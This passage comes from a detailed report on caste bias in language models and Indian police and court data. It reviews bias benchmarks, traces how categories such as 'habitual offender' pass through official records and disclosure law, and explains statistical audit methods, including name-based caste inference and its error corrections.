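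Asking for variety had uneven effects. When the researchers asked for "another" birth story, General castes became underrepresented in Rajasthan and Odisha. Asking for "a different" one brought the Rajasthan stories close to the state's real population. In Uttar Pradesh, General castes remained overrepresented by up to 43 points. The excess of Hindu stories barely changed in three of the four states. In Odisha, the requests produced more stories about tribal rituals, but these often described people as "tribal" without naming a tribe.

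The wedding stories contained far more inter-caste marriages than India does. Seth and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have chosen the bride's and groom's castes independently. If General castes, OBCs and SCs made up 30%, 50% and 20% of a state, independent choices would produce this share of mixed couples:

1 − (0.30² + 0.50² + 0.20²) = 62%

The rates in the stories roughly fit this explanation. GPT-4 could name castes but apparently did not apply one of the main social rules that maintain them.

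The paper attributes its population figures, including the OBC share, to the 2011 census, but that census counted only SCs and STs as separate groups, so the OBC and General shares must have come from elsewhere. An error of several points could not explain a 54-point gap, but it could matter for some of the smaller gaps.

Seth and colleagues also argue that GPT-4 exaggerates the dominance of groups that are already common in its training data. They find it implausible, for example, that Muslims were almost absent from that data. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they acknowledge that they lack good information about the training data, so they compare GPT-4's stories with the population instead. The training data could have been even more skewed than the stories.

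### Newer benchmarks

Results for language models become outdated quickly. *They are uncultured* (2024) found more severe harms for caste than for race in 1,920 conversations generated by eight models. Another widely reported result was that GPT-5 often completed "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit". Developers have released much stronger models since both results.

*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan et al., 2026) tested 11 models with questions that can't be answered from the prompt. A prompt might mention that one of two people wears a janeu, a sacred thread associated with Brahmins, and then ask which of them is the criminal. The correct answer is "unknown". Ten annotators in India checked which caste cues people there recognise.

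The bias score is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share that go against the stereotype. A model that gave 70 stereotyped answers, 10 opposite ones and 20 "unknowns" out of 100 would score 0.60. That was the average score for caste across the eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The table compares the caste score with those for three other characteristics and shows the effect of adding fairness instructions and five worked examples to the prompt.

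| Characteristic | Ordinary prompt | With instructions and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Caste | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Region | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Religion | 0.11 | 0.02 |

For most characteristics, stating the group openly brought the score close to zero, but caste was an exception in several models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.48 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.41 even when the prompt named the castes.

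Among the closed models, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 for implied caste and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.15. The researchers used only 600 questions for these models to save money, or about 50 for each characteristic in each setting, so the scores are imprecise. Both models are also small and cheap, so their scores are a poor guide to the leading systems of late 2026.

Researchers disagree about whether bias tests should use fixed answers or free text. Vedula and colleagues prefer fixed answers because they can be scored without a second model, which would have its own biases. *IndiCASA* (2025) scores free text, on the grounds that fixed answers can hide biases. *Lost in Translation* (2026) warns against using its scores to choose a model or to call one fair in a given language. It has 21 items on caste, tribal affiliation and labour migration, and native speakers checked only the Hindi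 versions.

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) describes a more recent but much smaller audit of Grok, Gemini and Claude, without giving version numbers. The auditor asked the models to name someone doing manual scavenging, the outlawed practice of removing human waste by hand. Grok gave the name Ramesh Valmiki, whose surname is associated with Dalit sanitation workers. The names Claude and Gemini gave had no such association. When the auditor asked for a more polished version of an email from "a Dalit researcher", Gemini dropped the word "Dalit". Claude kept the word in one biography and dropped it from another.

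Christopher, in *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias*, reports that ChatGPT made a similar change to a surname. When the sociologist Dhiraj Singha asked it to improve the English in a fellowship application, it also changed his surname to Sharma, which is associated with privileged castes.

Such edits could do more damage in legal work. Maharashtra's investigation platform summarises complaints for police officers. In 2023, the Punjab and Haryana High Court used ChatGPT in a bail case, according to a news report that Tripathi and colleagues cite. If a model summarised a complaint under the Prevention of Atrocities Act and dropped "Dalit" to make the wording neutral, the summary would omit a fact the prosecutor has to prove. None of the benchmarks above tests for this.

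### State records or ordinary text?

None of these studies shows that a model inherited a caste category from state records. A few offer clues about where models got such categories, and most point to ordinary text.

*Sima AIunty* (2026) had five models rate possible marriage partners from the four varnas and Dalit communities. The models rated matches within a caste highest and gave lower ratings the further apart two castes were in the traditional hierarchy, with an additional penalty for Dalits. Indian officials now mostly sort people into SC, ST and OBC, not varnas, so the models are more likely to have learned this order from religious writing, marriage advertisements and everyday discussion than from state records. However, the researchers chose the categories and did not test whether the models would rank the official ones the same way.

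*AmchiBias* (2026) gave five models pairs of sentences in English and Konkani, a language of Goa, and measured how often they preferred the stereotyped one. A score of 50% means no preference. For caste, the English scores ranged from 53.5% to 67.3%, but three models for Indian languages scored between 43.6% and 51.5% in Konkani. The paper attributes the English result to Indian web text, a plausible but untested explanation. The Konkani scores may be lower because castes have different names in Konkani, such as *Bamon* for Brahmin, or because the models understand little of the language.

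*Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) tested whether language models could tell SC from ST members of India's parliament by their names. It used 130 members who hold seats reserved for one group or the other, so their legal status is certain. On other lists of Indian names, accuracy depended heavily on whether a surname reveals caste. It reached 97.3% in a group with well-known SC surnames such as Paswan and Chamar.

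Scheduled Caste status exists only as a government classification, so a model that infers it from a surname has learned something about that classification. But it could have learned this without any police files in its training data, because the lists of Scheduled Castes are public and are repeated in encyclopedias, newspapers and exam guides.

This overlap makes the two sources hard to separate. Journalists copy castes from FIRs into news stories. Herbert Risley's 1891 survey of Bengal's castes is long out of copyright, so a collection of old books could include a colonial official's theories among its ordinary text. Court orders quote everyday speech, including the caste insults that someone is on trial for. A model that associates Pasis with crime could have learned this from any of these texts, and its answers would look the same whichever the source.

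The Hindi corpus's small size somewhat limits its influence on a model. It contains about 700 million tokens (words or parts of words), which would be less than 0.1% of a training set of one trillion. For large groups such as Brahmins and Dalits, novels, news and social media probably far outweigh court records. But if most of the text that mentions a small denotified tribe such as the Kuchbandhiya comes from police and court documents, those documents could determine most of what a model learns about the tribe. The main caste benchmarks concentrate on the best-known groups, so they are likely to miss this effect.

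Researchers with access to the training data could find every passage that names a community and sort them by source. If no court or police text mentioned the Kuchbandhiya, the model could not have inherited anything about them directly from those records, though what police wrote might still have reached it through news reports. If such text did mention them, the researchers would still need to find out whether it had changed the model.

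Developers could test the effect of state records by training one model on all the data and another with those records replaced by an equal amount of other text, then comparing their answers to the same questions. A company is unlikely to retrain its largest model for this, but a university could run a smaller test with the Hindi corpus of court records. It could fine-tune two copies of an open-weight model, one on the corpus as it is and one with every caste and tribe name masked, and give both the same bail cases with only the community changed. If changing the community affected the first copy's answers more, the names in the court records would be the likely cause. The second copy's answers might still change, because both copies would have started with whatever the original model had learned about caste.

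## Tracing a category through documents

In a provenance audit, the auditor examines where each field and code in a dataset came from and under what rules officials filled it in. The aim is to learn how caste names got into the court records and what officials meant by the labels beside them, which comparing fine-tuned models would not explain. The auditor needs documents rather than access to a model.

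### Six steps and a precedent

An audit of a police dataset would go like this:

1. List every field and every code it permits, and count how often each one occurs.
2. Find the form behind each field and the manual that tells officials how to fill it in.
3. Date each definition, and identify the law, rule or order that it comes from.
4. Match old code lists with new ones, noting where someone merged, split or dropped a category, as census clerks did with caste names.
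5. Find out who filled in the field, and by what rule.
6. Record which later datasets copied the field, and whether the definition went with it.

India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), did something close to this in the southern state of Tamil Nadu in 2006. Its *Audit Report (Civil) for the year ended 31 March 2006* covers the state's Crime and Criminal Information System, a police database older than CCTNS. The auditors downloaded ten years of data and compared it with the official code lists, police manuals and original station records.

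The database contained many errors. One first information report (FIR) recorded the loss of a black Boeing 747 worth 1,600 rupees, and many of the codes made no sense. Tamil Nadu's police had 29 ranks, but the database had 1,638 codes for them. One section of the criminal procedure code had 10 subsections in law and 150 in the database, and about 916,000 FIRs, or 17% of the total, had a wrong code as a result. After a police station moved from Coimbatore district to Coimbatore city, nobody updated the codes on its old FIRs, so the database no longer linked those cases to any existing station.

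Some fields existed but were nearly always empty. The database had almost all the FIRs, but data entry from the six other standard forms, including the arrest form, was 8.84% complete. Someone who saw only the list of fields would have thought the police had detailed digital descriptions of most people they arrested.

CAG's auditors could not study the software's design because the National Crime Records Bureau (NCRB) in Delhi had written the software and the state police did not have the design documents. The auditors did have access to the entire database on police premises, which is much more than outside researchers usually start with.

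Official forms also change. In the 2012 edition of *Crime in India*, the NCRB announced that it had revised its form for collecting crime statistics, partly to get more detail on women, children and "weaker sections". Anyone comparing figures from before and after the change has to check whether a new total reflects more crime or a category added to the form.

### Tracing "habitual offender"

The table applies the procedure to one field, "habitual offender". "Blank" means that no public document appears to give the answer.

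| Source document | Definition | Legal status | Who decides | Downstream use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goa's Habitual Offenders Act, 1976 | Repeated convictions since age 18, within a set number of years | In force in March 2025 | State government and district officers | Corrective settlements; copies in police databases: blank |
| Madhya Pradesh's prison law, 2024 | Prisoners jailed "repeatedly for their crimes" | Under challenge in the Supreme Court | Not stated in the definition | Separate wards, refusal of parole |
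| National prison statistics | Convicts with an earlier conviction, according to a press report | Statistical heading | Prison departments | Published totals |
| Older national arrest form | None on the form, which uses the word "recidivist" | Police form | Arresting officer | CCTNS; copies in court and prison databases: blank |
| CCTNS field and code lists | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| National predictive policing framework, 2026 | Blank ("repeat offenders") | Announced by the home ministry | Blank | Blank |

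The definition of "habitual offender" changes between the first row and the third. Mampatta reports in *Share of 'habitual offenders' among convicts lowest since 2016* that 3,333 of the 104,735 people convicted in 2021, or 3.2%, had prior convictions. If the bureau counts anyone with a prior conviction as a habitual offender, a man convicted once in 1998 and again in 2021 is a habitual offender in the national figures but not under Goa's law.

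By 2022 the share had fallen to 1.9%. The drop may reflect less reoffending, but an auditor would first check whether prisons had changed how they classify people. Shankar IAS Parliament also notes that nine states told the central government they had no habitual offender law or no use for one. A prison in a state without such a law can still label convicts habitual offenders, but it must be following some other rule, perhaps one in its own manual.

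Even "prior conviction" depends on a rule about which convictions to record. Instructions from the Punjab and Haryana High Court list offences that belong in the conviction registers, including some under the Stage Carriages Act of 1861, which regulated horse-drawn coaches. The instructions include these offences because the Act punishes each repeat offence more severely. Few people can have such a conviction today, but the example shows that a modern yes-or-no field can depend on a very old rule.

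There is little public evidence for CCTNS. Delhi Police's *CCTNS Registration Manual* (2019) covers some other categories. Its contents list shows that the station chief proposes an externment (an order that bans someone from an area), an assistant commissioner forwards it, and a deputy commissioner approves or rejects it. The list has no heading for habitual offenders or history sheets, but a field for them could be part of another form, and Madhya Pradesh has put its own history sheets into the system. The manual also describes version 4.5 of the software, while the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Crime and Criminal Tracking Network & Systems (CCTNS)* page mentions an agreement for version 5.0.

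A document called the "Data Sharing Matrix" could fill several of the blanks in the last column. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, a Supreme Court committee approved it for the linked criminal justice system. The matrix should show whether a police label reaches the prison database. Government file notes on the project, *ICJS Notings*, suggest that officials expected states to enter more complete data if other agencies could reuse it.

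### What an audit can prove

A category's descent is easiest to prove when a later document names or copies an earlier one. Madhya Pradesh's police regulations still require a register of criminal tribes, so one page of them is enough to prove the link. To trace "habitual offender", an auditor needs the 1949–50 committee's recommendation, the repeal of the Criminal Tribes Act and the state laws that replaced it. The phrase alone proves little, because Britain passed a Habitual Criminals Act in 1869, two years before the Criminal Tribes Act, and many countries have repeat-offender laws unconnected to caste.

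Manuals describe how officials should fill in a field, but officials may not follow them. In Tamil Nadu, the auditors found 87,063 FIRs whose investigating officer codes were not on the official list. To find out what officials do, a researcher needs a sample of completed forms and, ideally, interviews with the people who completed them.

An audit of records also can't show that a model uses a field. A developer may drop the column before training, or training may give it almost no weight. If an auditor found "habitual offender" in CCTNS and a prediction tool drew on CCTNS, the connection would count as source-linked. To call it documented, the auditor would need the tool's list of inputs, its code or a technical paper like the one that lists the fields in Delhi's hotspot dataset.

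### What documentation standards ask

Much of this work would be unnecessary if datasets came with their histories. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that every dataset have a document answering standard questions. The questions include whether the data identifies subpopulations and how, whether it reveals sensitive facts such as ethnic origin, who collected it, and whether the raw version still exists. Bender and Friedman's *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018) asks for the demographics of both the people whose language is in a dataset and the people who labelled it. It also asks that a dataset built from an older one include the older one's statement.

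Neither standard specifically covers which law created a category or when its definition changed. A developer could truthfully write that police recorded each person as SC, ST, OBC or General without mentioning that a community can be OBC on one government's list and not on another's. Jennifer Mickel's *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) goes further, with a template for recording why a dataset's makers chose their racial categories and how they assigned people to them. For datasets that already exist, *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) offers questions for users, archivists and people worried about how a dataset describes their community.

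Archivists have dealt with similar problems for much longer. They keep the records of one office together, in their original order where possible, because each file is easier to understand beside the others. The international standard for describing archives has entries for the history of the office, everyone who has held the records since, and any records that were destroyed. In *Lessons from Archives* (2020), Jo and Gebru recommended that machine-learning researchers borrow from archival practice. A history sheet described in this way would still be linked to its police station and to the regulation that let a superintendent open it without a conviction. Those links are lost when a programmer copies "yes" from the sheet into a spreadsheet.

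### How often researchers explain their categories

*Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) argues that analysts treat race as a simple personal attribute, although states helped create racial categories as a hierarchy and the meanings of those categories keep changing. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) adds that researchers often adopt such categories with little attention to their history or to whether they suit the research question. Neither paper counts how often this happens, but later studies largely support their arguments.

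*How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (2020), by Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, examined 92 image databases used for facial analysis. Most of the databases gave no source for their definitions of race and gender, and few explained how the labels were assigned. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (2023), by Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, reviewed 60 papers from the leading conference on algorithmic fairness. Few of the papers described how they had chosen their racial categories, and even fewer justified the choice. These papers came from fairness specialists, so papers in other fields may well explain their categories even less often.

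General documentation is also uneven. Yang, Liang and Zou analysed 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024). Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Even a filled section may contain no useful information about categories.

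The more recent evidence is harder to use because it shows how often researchers name a group in their abstracts, not whether they define it. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 77 papers at ten AI venues whose abstracts named Black communities. It calls this a lower bound because its labels missed abstracts that referred to these communities only indirectly, for example as "dark-skinned patients". No similar count for caste appears to exist.

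*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) carefully documents the labels it adds to a collection of 400 million captioned images, and acknowledges that no set of racial or ethnic categories can be objectively valid. To collect examples for each category, the researchers searched the captions for related words and kept the images for which three AI models agreed with the caption. In those examples, "South Asian" therefore means someone whom a caption and three models all associated with that label. Readers can trace exactly how the label was assigned, but it may still be wrong about the person in the picture.

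### What Indian police have to disclose

Sambasivan and colleagues warn that fairness research takes for granted public datasets and information laws that may not serve researchers outside the West. India has a strong information law on paper, *The Right to Information Act, 2005*, which requires public authorities to publish the manuals their staff use, the categories of documents they hold and details of their electronic information. Citizens can request other records, including contracts and electronic data, without giving a reason, and officials normally have 30 days to reply.

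Officials may refuse a request if disclosure would harm national security, impede an investigation or damage a company's competitive position. They can also release part of a record and withhold the rest. Most exemptions, though not the one for security, stop applying to matters more than 20 years old. This could make it easier to get the design documents that the auditors in Tamil Nadu couldn't study. That software dates from 1996, so the NCRB would now have fewer grounds for withholding the documents, if it still has them.

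In October 2020 Anushka Jain, a digital-rights advocate, asked Delhi Police how accurate their facial recognition was and which databases they searched with it. They refused, citing commercial confidence under "section 8(d)", which does not exist. In *Anushka Jain vs Delhi Police* (2022), the Central Information Commission found that the actual exemption, section 8(1)(d), did not apply either, and ordered a new reply within three weeks. The decision helps anyone who requests a list of fields, but it came 20 months after the request, and police could have replaced the software in that time.

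The commission has been less helpful when intelligence agencies are involved. According to Governance Now's *CIC revokes its order on disclosure of RAW software* (2010), in 2010 it withdrew an order to disclose details of a program called Anveshak because the developer had worked on it with India's foreign intelligence agency, which is exempt from the law. A police tool built jointly with such an agency could be just as hard to examine.

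Tender documents sometimes reveal more than a request does. *RFP NAFRS*, the government's call for bids for a national facial recognition system, sets out functional requirements, a standard for face images and plans for integration. But a tender describes what the government wanted to buy, so an auditor would still need the contract and the finished system's field list.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has since narrowed the right to information law. Officials previously had to release personal information if the larger public interest justified it. The new wording, quoted in the law firm Fox Mandal's note *SC Hears Petitions Challenging DPDP Act Provisions Diluting the RTI* (2026), exempts any "information which relates to personal information". Blank forms, code lists and the number of people under each code should remain available, since they identify nobody. Completed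 history sheets will be much harder to get, even when an auditor wants them only to check how officers apply a rule.

Another clause, section 8(2), still covers disclosure in the public interest. According to a legal opinion attributed to Attorney General R. Venkataramani and reported by The Hindu, the clause "mandates" disclosure when the public interest outweighs the harm. But under its wording an authority "may allow" access, which makes it easier for a reluctant police department to refuse.

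The Supreme Court is considering whether the change is constitutional. It declined to suspend the Act in February 2026, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2026). In August, Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked whether the law could ban disclosure outright or had to take "a proportionate approach", according to Roy's *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information?* The court listed the pending petitions for 17 November, along with a new one described in Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026). No ruling appears to have followed.

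Most of the data protection rules take effect only in May 2027. People will then be able to ask many organisations for a summary of their personal data and have errors corrected, but section 17(1)(c) exempts data used to prevent or investigate crime. A Pardhi man in Bhopal will be able to get this summary from his phone company, but police can refuse to tell him what is in his history sheet.

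## Testing data and models for hidden categories

A provenance audit relies on documents, but an auditor with access to the data or the model can also test for caste directly. Nearly all of these tests require knowing the caste of at least some people in the data. If the developer has deleted the caste column, the auditor has to find that information elsewhere or infer it, often from names.

### Predicting the deleted column

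An auditor can test whether a dataset still reveals caste after the caste column has been deleted. This takes a sample of records that include each person's caste, perhaps from an older copy of the file. The auditor trains a model on some of these records to predict caste from the remaining fields. If the model does better than guesswork on the records held back from training, some field or combination of fields is a proxy for caste. Repeating the test with one field removed at a time shows which fields matter most.

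Overall accuracy is misleading when the group is small. In the earlier settlement example, a program that assigned everyone in the settlement, and nobody else, to the community would classify 93.5% of the district's people correctly. That is only slightly better than the 90% it would get by assigning nobody to the community, even though it would find 80% of the community's members. Auditors should therefore also report the share of members found.

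An auditor who fails to predict caste from the data may only have used too simple a model or left out a revealing field. Sambasivan and colleagues warn that postcodes are less informative in India than in many Western cities, because slums and expensive houses often share one. Spending on beef or pork, however, can indicate religion or caste. Accurate predictions show that the data contains a proxy for caste, but not that the audited model uses it. Predicting caste from that model's scores alone tests this more directly.

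### Measuring what one field reveals

A field can reveal caste and still have a legitimate use. An auditor may therefore want to know how much it reveals about people who are already alike in the ways that should count, such as the charge they face. Conditional mutual information measures this:

I(X; G | Z) = Σ p(x, g, z) × log₂ [ p(x, g | z) / ( p(x | z) × p(g | z) ) ]

X is the field under test, G is the group and Z is the set of legitimate predictors. The sum runs over every combination of their values. The fraction compares how often two values, such as a surname and a caste, occur together among people with the same Z to how often they would by chance. The formula gives the average amount, in bits, that an auditor who already knows Z learns about someone's group from X. A result of zero means that X adds no information about the group beyond Z.

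The result depends on what the auditor puts into Z. In the settlement example, uncertainty about a person's community is 0.47 bits, and knowing the address reduces it to 0.26 bits. A surname that identified the community perfectly would therefore score 0.47 bits with nothing held fixed, but only 0.26 bits if the auditor treated address as legitimate and put it in Z. Holding past arrests fixed could hide even more, because arrests may already reflect how police treat each caste.

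Small samples cause the opposite error. If every surname in a file occurs only once, each will seem to identify its owner's caste perfectly. Auditors can check for this by shuffling the caste labels among people with the same Z and recalculating the score. Any information that remains after shuffling is due to chance.

### Changing only the name or place

A counterfactual test needs access to a working model, but not to its code. The auditor submits the same case twice, changing only a group marker such as the surname, and subtracts one score from the other. The average difference over many cases and names is the estimated effect of the marker. Most of the language-model tests described earlier work this way.

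Social scientists used this design on people first. *It's All in the Name* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2020) cites an experiment in Mumbai that gave fictitious migrants Hindu or Muslim names to compare residents' attitudes towards them. Names also suggest class, region and age, so one pair of names cannot isolate caste. An auditor needs many names for each group, with similar first names across groups.

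The test can also miss a proxy that the auditor leaves unchanged. If a model uses only addresses, swapping surnames will have no effect, even if the model flags people from one community far more often. Swapping the surname, father's name and address together is more realistic, but it does not show which change mattered. If the auditor also changes occupation, income and schooling, the altered record describes a different person, and some of those differences may justify a different score.

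Kondmann and Zhu compared matched villages in their night-lights audit because researchers cannot change the caste of a real village. Matching accounts only for differences recorded in the data, so it is weaker evidence than changing one input and running the model again.

### Looking inside a model

A neural network converts each case into long lists of numbers before producing an answer. A probe is a small, separate classifier trained to predict caste from those numbers. It usually multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. To use a probe, an auditor needs access to the model's internal numbers and a set of cases with known castes.

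Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, built something close to a probe, which used the numbers a text model produced for Lebanese names to identify each person's religious sect. It was right 40% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing among the seven sects. The same kind of classifier could test whether a bail model's internal values distinguish Pasis from Brahmins, but nobody appears to have published such a test for an Indian police or welfare system.

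A probe may succeed because of what it learned in its own training rather than what the model encodes. If the same surnames appear in the probe's training and test data, it can memorise which caste goes with each. Auditors can hold some surnames back, or give surnames random labels and see whether the probe learns those equally well. Even if the probe passes these checks, the model may never use the information it detects. A stronger test is to remove the pattern the probe relied on and check whether the model's answers change.

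Other methods work backwards from a model's output to its input. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used one, layer-wise relevance propagation, to show how each letter affected the predictions of a network that infers religion from names. F, Q and Z pushed predictions towards Muslim, and P, V and X towards non-Muslim. A similar method could show whether the word "Pasi" contributed to a prediction by a model that processes court orders.

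### Inferring religion and caste from names

If no record of caste survives, names are often the only practical way to compare groups, and they work well for religion. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi trained their programs on a survey of more than 115,000 rural households. Their best program for combined names used the respondent's name and that of a parent or spouse. Ash, Asher and colleagues (2025), in *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary*, used a neural network to sort judges and defendants in more than five million criminal cases into Muslims and non-Muslims. ThePrint reports their accuracy figure.

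*Decoding Demographic un-fairness from Indian Names* (Vahini, Bantupalli and colleagues, 2022) trained caste classifiers on records from a national engineering entrance exam. It used only two classes, "General" and "Reserved", and grouped SC, ST and OBC candidates under "Reserved". Dasanaike asked Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google language model, to choose among General, SC, ST and OBC.

| Study | Names from | Categories | Result |
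|---|---|---|---|
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Rural household survey | Six religions | Finds 96% of Muslims; 97% of its "Muslim" labels are correct |
| Ash and colleagues | Labelled names outside the training set | Muslim or non-Muslim | Over 97% correct |
| Vahini and colleagues | Engineering exam | General or Reserved | 73% correct, or 75% with the candidate's state |
| Dasanaike | Bihar land records | SC, ST, OBC or General | 75.3% correct |
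| Dasanaike | Rajasthan village heads | SC, ST, OBC or General | 57.7% correct |

Dasanaike's samples had equal numbers from each of four categories, so guessing would be right only 25% of the time. With two categories, guessing would be right at least half the time, so the 73% is less impressive. In the test on SC and ST members of parliament described earlier, Gemini was right 99.2% of the time, but the members are public figures, and it may have drawn on training data about some of them instead of inferring their status from their names.

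Religion is easier to infer from names partly because of language. Muslim names in South Asia come mostly from Arabic, Persian and Turkish, while Hindu names have Sanskrit or Dravidian roots. Names are less useful for religions without such a clear difference. The program that identified 96% of Muslims identified only 69% of Christians and 48% of Jains. It classified most of the Christians and Jains it missed as Hindus, probably in part because many Christian converts keep their Hindu names.

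No comparable difference in language separates one Hindu caste from another. Many castes can share a surname, such as Patil, and *Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth* (2026) notes that the last word of a name often is not the part that indicates caste. *Who Is in Justice* (2021), which studied more than a million cases at the Patna High Court in Bihar, found that "caste neutral" names were becoming more common. The SC and ST lists contain more than 1,000 groups, according to Pew Research Center's *Measuring caste in India*, and they differ by state, so even knowing someone's caste may not be enough to determine their official category.

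Ash and colleagues did not try to classify caste because, according to Zee News' *Study adopts name-analysis to investigate bias in the Indian Judiciary*, they found it too complex and hierarchical to divide into two groups. Instead, they checked whether judges favoured defendants who shared their surname, and found some favouritism only when the surname was rare. Sharing a rare surname may be better evidence of a shared caste than sharing a common one.

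### How naming errors change an audit

In a hypothetical audit of 10,000 people, 1,000 belong to the group under study. A name classifier correctly identifies 70% of the members and wrongly includes 5% of everyone else. The audited model flags 30% of the group and 10% of others, so the true gap is 20 percentage points.

| | Real members | Others | Total | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier says "member" | 700 | 450 | 1,150 | 210 + 45 = 255 |
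| Classifier says "other" | 300 | 8,550 | 8,850 | 90 + 855 = 945 |

The auditor sees that the model flagged 255 of 1,150 supposed members, or 22.2%, and 945 of 8,850 supposed others, or 10.7%. The gap appears to be 11.5 points. This happens because 39.1% of the supposed members are not members, and 3.4% of the supposed others are. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, give the general rule:

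apparent gap = true gap × (1 − 0.391 − 0.034) = 20 × 0.575 = 11.5

An auditor who knows how often the classifier errs can divide 11.5 by 0.575 and recover the 20 points. Those error rates are rarely available for a new set of names, but the census can help. Suppose the classifier labels 57% of residents as SC in a village where the census says 80% are, and 18% in a village where 20% are. If m is the share of SC residents whom it labels correctly and w is the share of others whom it labels wrongly:

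0.8m + 0.2w = 0.57

0.2m + 0.8w = 0.18

The solution is m = 70% and w = 5%. Chasalow and colleagues apply the same reasoning to many places and types of name to estimate how common each type is within each group. The method assumes that members of a group have similar names wherever they live. That assumption would fail across India as a whole, because SC surnames in Bihar and Maharashtra are very different, but it may be reasonable within a district. Chasalow and colleagues tested their method on American and Lebanese records, not on caste.

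### When names and flags are related

The calculation also assumes that, within each group, the classifier's errors are unrelated to the model's flags. The model must be as likely to flag members the classifier misses as members it identifies, and as likely to flag outsiders the classifier mislabels as outsiders it labels correctly. A model that uses surnames breaks this assumption. Suppose it flags 40% of people whose names the classifier associates with the group, whether or not they belong to it, but flags 30% of all members and 10% of all others. The auditor would then see rates of 40% and 8.4%, a gap of almost 32 points when the true gap is 20.

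Much of the research on this problem comes from American lending, where the law forbids lenders to ask about race for many kinds of loan. Regulators have instead estimated each borrower's race from their surname and neighbourhood, including in a case that ended in a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, explain why this approach can exaggerate the gap between groups. In one example, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and no one in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 members of the advantaged group and 30 of the other, and the poor one has the reverse. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the other, but an auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group will calculate 100% and 0%.

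Chen and colleagues suggest using probabilities instead of firm labels. Each person in the rich neighbourhood then counts as 70% of one group and 30% of the other, and the auditor recovers the true 40-point gap. This works because, within a neighbourhood, a person's group makes no difference to the decision. The same would be true of a model that used only surnames and addresses, if the auditor's probabilities correctly accounted for both. It would not be true if police officers could see a suspect's caste certificate or recognised the family.

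Without such assumptions, names often aren't enough to determine the answer. Suppose 60 of the 100 people with a certain surname belong to a caste, and a model flags 30 of the 100. The share of members flagged could be anywhere from 0%, if none of the 30 are members, to 50%, if all of them are. If 95 of the 100 were members, the share would have to be between 26% and 32%. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows how to calculate the full range of gaps that fit the data. A wide range is a reason not to report one precise figure. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) shows that, under certain conditions, two simpler estimates can serve as the ends of the range.

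A classifier with accurate probabilities can still misestimate gaps between groups. Dasanaike trained a classifier on American names, and its probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 70% probability, for example, were correct about 70% of the time. Its estimates of racial gaps in party registration were still wrong by an average of 24.5 percentage points, and none of the six uncertainty ranges for those gaps included the true figure.

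Errors can also be more common for some members of a group than for others. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026), also by Dasanaike, studied women in North Carolina who had changed their surnames and lived with a man of another race who shared the new one. Imputation correctly identified 13.5% of the Asian women from their current surnames and 40.1% from their earlier ones. These women also differed politically from other Asian women, so the errors distorted comparisons of men and women. An Indian audit could similarly misclassify women who marry outside their caste and take their husband's name.

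Researchers do not always correct for errors in inferring caste from names. Vahini and colleagues applied a caste model with about 72% accuracy to four million accounts on Koo, an Indian social network. They calculated each user's "voice" by multiplying followers by posts, and reported that General castes had 10.47 times as much as Reserved castes. The paper reports no adjustment for misclassified accounts, so the true ratio could be quite different.

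### Errors in the target variable

Many fairness audits compare error rates across groups. A false positive is a person the model flags who, according to the data, did not do what it predicted. A false negative is a person it does not flag who, according to the data, did. Both rates depend on the recorded outcome, which may be wrong in different ways for different groups, so a model with equal error rates may appear fair even if it is not.

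Suppose two communities have 1,000 people each, and 50 people in each commit an offence. Police record 30 of the offenders in the first community and 10 in the second. In both communities, a model flags 80% of people with a record and 10% of people without one, so its error rates measured against police records are identical. If it flags unrecorded offenders at the same 10% rate as people who did nothing, it flags 26 of the 50 offenders in the first community but only 12 of the 50 in the second.

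Wrongful records make the problem worse. If police also write up 40 innocent people from the first community, perhaps for being outside at night, the model will flag 32 of them, and the audit will count all 32 flags as correct.

Researchers can find errors of this kind by asking people in an anonymous survey about offences they have committed, then dividing each group's recorded rate by its survey rate. In the settlement example, this would give the recording rates of 60% and 20% if people answered honestly. Surveys of victims, like the one in Bogotá, can do the same for crime reports.

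People may hide offences from the survey's interviewers, and a community with a long history of police surveillance may hide more. The survey also has to cover the same offences, places and dates as the police files. Small communities are expensive to survey. To measure a 5% offending rate to within one percentage point, a survey needs about 1,800 people from each group. If a denotified tribe made up 1% of a state's population, a random sample of the whole state would need over 180,000 people to include that many. Sampling only the tribe's settlements would cost far less but would miss members who live elsewhere.

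### Why a proxy does not prove descent

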